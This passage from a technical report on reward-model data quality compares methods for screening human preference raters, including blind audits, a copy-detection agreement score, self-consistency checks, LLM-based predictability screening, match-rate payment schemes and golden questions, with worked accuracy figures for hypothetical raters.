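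*OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems with several images, sampled a random 5% of new or changed annotations each week, spread across problem types and difficulty levels. Senior reviewers judged these annotations without knowing who had made them. The project did not select preference raters, so it shows that such audits are practical but not that they produce a better reward model.

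An auditor who shares the model's mistakes will reject labels that correct those mistakes. Hiding the model's choice should help, and so should having auditors choose between the responses themselves, as with the new labels in JABER, instead of approving an existing choice. Auditors also need time and tools to check facts, which makes each audit much more expensive than an ordinary label.

### Agreement that the model can't explain

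The score that Zhang and colleagues designed to catch workers who copy an LLM also addresses the problem of shared errors, and it requires no audits. It uses agreement between raters, after removing the part that the LLM's choices could explain:

1. Have an LLM label the pairs, and group the pairs by its choice.
2. Within a group, find a pair that the rater and a second rater both labelled. Add a point if they made the same choice.
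3. Compare the rater's label on that pair with the second rater's label on a different pair in the group. Subtract a point if they match.
4. Average the results over many such comparisons.

A rater who always copies the LLM gives every pair in a group the same label, so the points they gain and lose cancel out on average. To score well, a rater has to disagree with the LLM on the same pairs as other raters do.

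If raters' errors are independent given whether the model is right, the expected score is proportional to a_R + a_W − 1, which is 0.80 for the expert, 0.40 for the careless rater and 0.05 for the follower. The follower drops from first place to last, and the scoring doesn't require the correct answers. But the score is also proportional to the other raters' average value of a_R + a_W − 1, so in a pool made up mostly of followers, everyone would score close to zero, including the expert.

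Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 comparisons of LLM responses, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats who submitted GPT-4's labels, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The score separated cheats from real raters with an average AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Four other methods, including simple agreement between raters, averaged 0.65 to 0.70. At the tenth percentile of trials, the score's AUC was 0.77, while the others' were 0.45 or lower.

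The method works less well when workers copy from a different LLM than the one developers use to group the pairs. It can also reward a bias that raters share with each other but not with the LLM. The test shows that the method can detect copying, but the figures for the expert and the follower are only calculations.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Developers can also test whether raters are consistent with their own earlier judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four kinds of check:

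- Temporal consistency: does the person judge the same item in the same way on different occasions?
- Framing consistency: does the judgment survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of the responses?
- Cross-item consistency: does the person take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

These checks don't penalise a rater for contradicting a model. Suppose the three example raters label the same pairs twice, with the same chance of a mistake each time. The expert repeats 82% of choices, the careless rater 58% and the follower 89%. A cutoff of 70% removes the careless rater and keeps the expert, whatever the screening model's accuracy. But it also keeps the follower, who scores highest. If the follower's mistakes come from a fixed habit, such as always choosing the warmer response, the follower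 could repeat close to 100% of choices.

A strict cutoff for self-consistency could remove much of the workforce. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as a contradiction. Overall, 20% of these cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were contradictions, but the median annotator's rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is presumably so much higher than the overall rate because the people with the most repeated items were more consistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation between annotators, so a questionnaire at recruitment is unlikely to replace checks with repeated items.

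Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that consistency can't show whether raters understood the question as intended. They recommend interviews with raters or statistical comparisons between groups to find differences in how they interpreted the question.

### Predicting a rater from the rater's own labels

Repeated items use up part of the labelling budget. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) avoid them in *ARTICLE* by testing how well a language model can predict a rater's labels from the rater's other labels. They expect people who judge similar items alike to be easier to predict. They also presented the work in a student abstract at the 2025 AAAI conference.

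The team used two collections of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity, and converted the ratings to "offensive" or "non-offensive". For each annotator, they put ten randomly chosen labels into a prompt for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and had it predict that annotator's other labels. They then removed annotators for whom the model's predictions had an F1 score below a cutoff. One flagged annotator had labeled a friendly comment about former students offensive and a comment with a racial slur non-offensive.

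To evaluate the selection, the team combined the remaining labels by political group and had Mistral-7B predict each group's verdicts. They compared the results with those from CrowdTruth, an established method that scores annotators by how well they agree with one another. The table gives F1 scores for the predictions at an ARTICLE cutoff of 0.45.

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
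|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

At this cutoff, ARTICLE kept about 70% of annotators in the first dataset and 55% in the second, and more than 80% of the comments in both. Cutoffs above 0.5 brought little further improvement and sometimes made the predictions slightly worse.

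The improvement is weaker evidence of better labels than it looks, because the team removed annotators whose labels Mistral-7B predicted poorly, then used the same model to measure how predictable the remaining labels were. Some improvement would be likely even if the removed labels were sound, and there was no answer key to check them against. The scores for individual annotators were also noisy. The first dataset assigned comments in sets of 20, so an annotator with one set had only ten labels left for the test after ten went into the prompt.

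Which annotators failed the screen depended partly on the model. Dutta and colleagues took the lower-scoring half of annotators under each of two models, and the overlap figures imply that 75% to 81% of the people in one half were also in the other, compared with 50% for two random halves. Democrats generally had the highest retention rates, so screening also changed the political balance of the pool.

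ARTICLE could in principle protect a rater who always prefers correct arithmetic to a warm tone, because the rater's labels follow a pattern even when they contradict the screening model. However, the predicting model must be able to detect that pattern. If it can't do the arithmetic, the careful rater's choices may look erratic, while a rater who always chooses the warmer response will be easy to predict and will pass. Dutta and colleagues note that the method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and they tested it only on offensive speech.

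### Monitoring and paying preference annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares repeated labels with expert audits specifically for preference data. It assumes that an annotator gives a pair full attention with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. When careful, the annotator follows a personal preference, which may differ from the expert's. The chance that two labels match is then:

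- (1 + c·η) / 2 for an annotator and an expert, where c is higher when both have clear preferences and usually agree
- (1 + (1 − δ)·η) / 2 for an annotator's first and second label on the same pair, where δ (delta) measures how unstable careful judgments are

Suppose developers want to distinguish an annotator who is careful on every pair from one who is careful on 80% of pairs. The table shows how many pairs it takes for the expected gap between the two annotators' match rates to reach twice its standard error.

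| Check | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, careful on 80% | Pairs needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels, δ = 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.892 | 45 |
| Expert, every pair splits people 90/10 | 0.820 | 0.756 | 320 |
| Repeated labels, δ = 0.64 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 1,400 |
| Expert, every pair splits people 70/30 | 0.580 | 0.564 | 7,600 |

Repeated labels work best when careful people almost always give the same answer twice. The paper uses δ = 0.02 in its main simulations of payment schemes and argues that the value should be small. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side only 68% of the time after three days. If they were fully careful, δ was 0.64, and repeated labels lose most of their advantage. If they were sometimes careless, δ was lower. Repeating a pair within the same session would probably give a higher match rate, but partly because people remember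 their first answer.

The paper estimates that expert audits need 100 to 500 labels per annotator for three of the four real datasets it examined. The fourth, from Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the true share of people who prefer each response is known. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to re-examine a few hundred of them for a weekly audit. The paper points out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

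Repeated labels can catch raters who choose as if by coin flip, but can miss those who follow a consistent rule. Someone who always chooses the longer response, or copies an LLM that gives stable answers, will have a high match rate. Swapping the order of the responses in the second showing would catch a person who always clicks on the left.

The paper also asks how companies should pay annotators when they can see match rates but not effort. One scheme pays a bonus to anyone who matches on enough repeated pairs. Another raises pay steadily with the share of matches. For each scheme, the researchers calculate how far the company falls short of the ideal case, in which it could observe effort directly:

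- Under the bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked pairs.
- Under steadily rising pay, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other payment rule can shrink it at a faster rate.

Raising n from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under the bonus and to 25% under steadily rising pay. The bonus does worse because annotators can reduce their effort as the test becomes more precise, until they are only just safe from failing. These results assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay. If they cared only about average pay, steadily rising pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

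The support for these schemes comes from proofs and simulations, and some of the simulations were calibrated on real preference data. The researchers did not pay anyone under either scheme. If pay were proportional to agreement with the screening model, the follower would earn 27% more than the expert, and the expert could earn more by guessing what the model prefers. Paying for repeated choices removes that incentive but gives annotators no reason to find the correct answer.

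### Screening only for carelessness

Developers who mainly worry about careless work can still screen raters by agreement rate, but with a low cutoff. *Auto-Features* planned a rule that adds some protection for correct disagreement by flagging a person only for poor agreement with both the model and other people.

Another option is to test raters only on pairs where the model is very confident. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose "golden questions", test items with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched more than 90% of human labels for the 10% of pairs where it was most confident.

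The method was then tested with 90 annotators on Prolific, and compared with questions that gave an open instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every test item were more accurate on the other pairs than those who failed at least one. The gap was larger with golden questions, probably because they are harder to spot. This is evidence about preference raters, though accuracy here meant agreement with the dataset's existing labels.

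Golden questions measure attention, not the ability to correct the model. If the reward model is confident that the $96 response to the shirt problem is better, that pair could become a golden question, and raters who do the calculation would fail it. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the chosen questions, which should remove most such cases. Allowing a few mistakes also seems wise, because a rater who answers 95% of golden questions correctly has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right.

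Developers could instead screen raters with a model from a different company, hoping that its mistakes differ from those of the model they want to improve. If both models have an accuracy of 0.8 and err independently, the follower's agreement falls from 0.94 with the original model to 0.67 with the second, below the expert's 0.74. But Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.4 between models from different families. With that correlation, the follower's agreement with the second model is 0.78, still 4 points above the expert's, compared with 20 points above for the original model. This calculation assumes that the follower shares errors with the second model only where the two models' errors overlap.

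### Verified answers and an unscreened share

An agreement rate does not show a_W, but developers can measure it using pairs on which they know the model is wrong. They can verify the answers once and give the same pairs to every rater. Ten such pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the expert, who should get about nine right, from the follower, who should get about one. Distinguishing the expert from the careless rater would take about 30.

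The test must also include pairs that the model gets right, or a rater who always contradicted the model would get a perfect score. Most of the effort would go into finding and verifying the model's mistakes. The retrieval step in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which looks for pairs similar to those the reward model did badly on, could supply candidates. However, raters who catch the mistakes developers already know about may still miss others. This proposal is untested as a way to select preference raters, although it needs fewer assumptions than the other scores.

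With any screen, developers can set aside a random share of raters before screening begins and keep all of that group's labels for testing. These raters should label randomly chosen pairs, and developers should not train on their labels.

Unlike labels from followers alone, the mixed pool's unscreened labels rank a perfect reward model above the screening model, but only by 2.7 percentage points. Developers would need about 1,100 pairs with one label each for that lead to be twice its standard error. They would need only about 220 labels if they collected them just where the two models disagree, which is on one pair in five. Developers could also use the same labels to test whether a screen helps, by comparing a reward model trained with it to one trained without it.

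These figures are calculated for a hypothetical pool of raters. If followers made up more than about 43% of the pool, the screening model would score higher than the perfect model, and developers would need verified answers to discover that the test was misleading.
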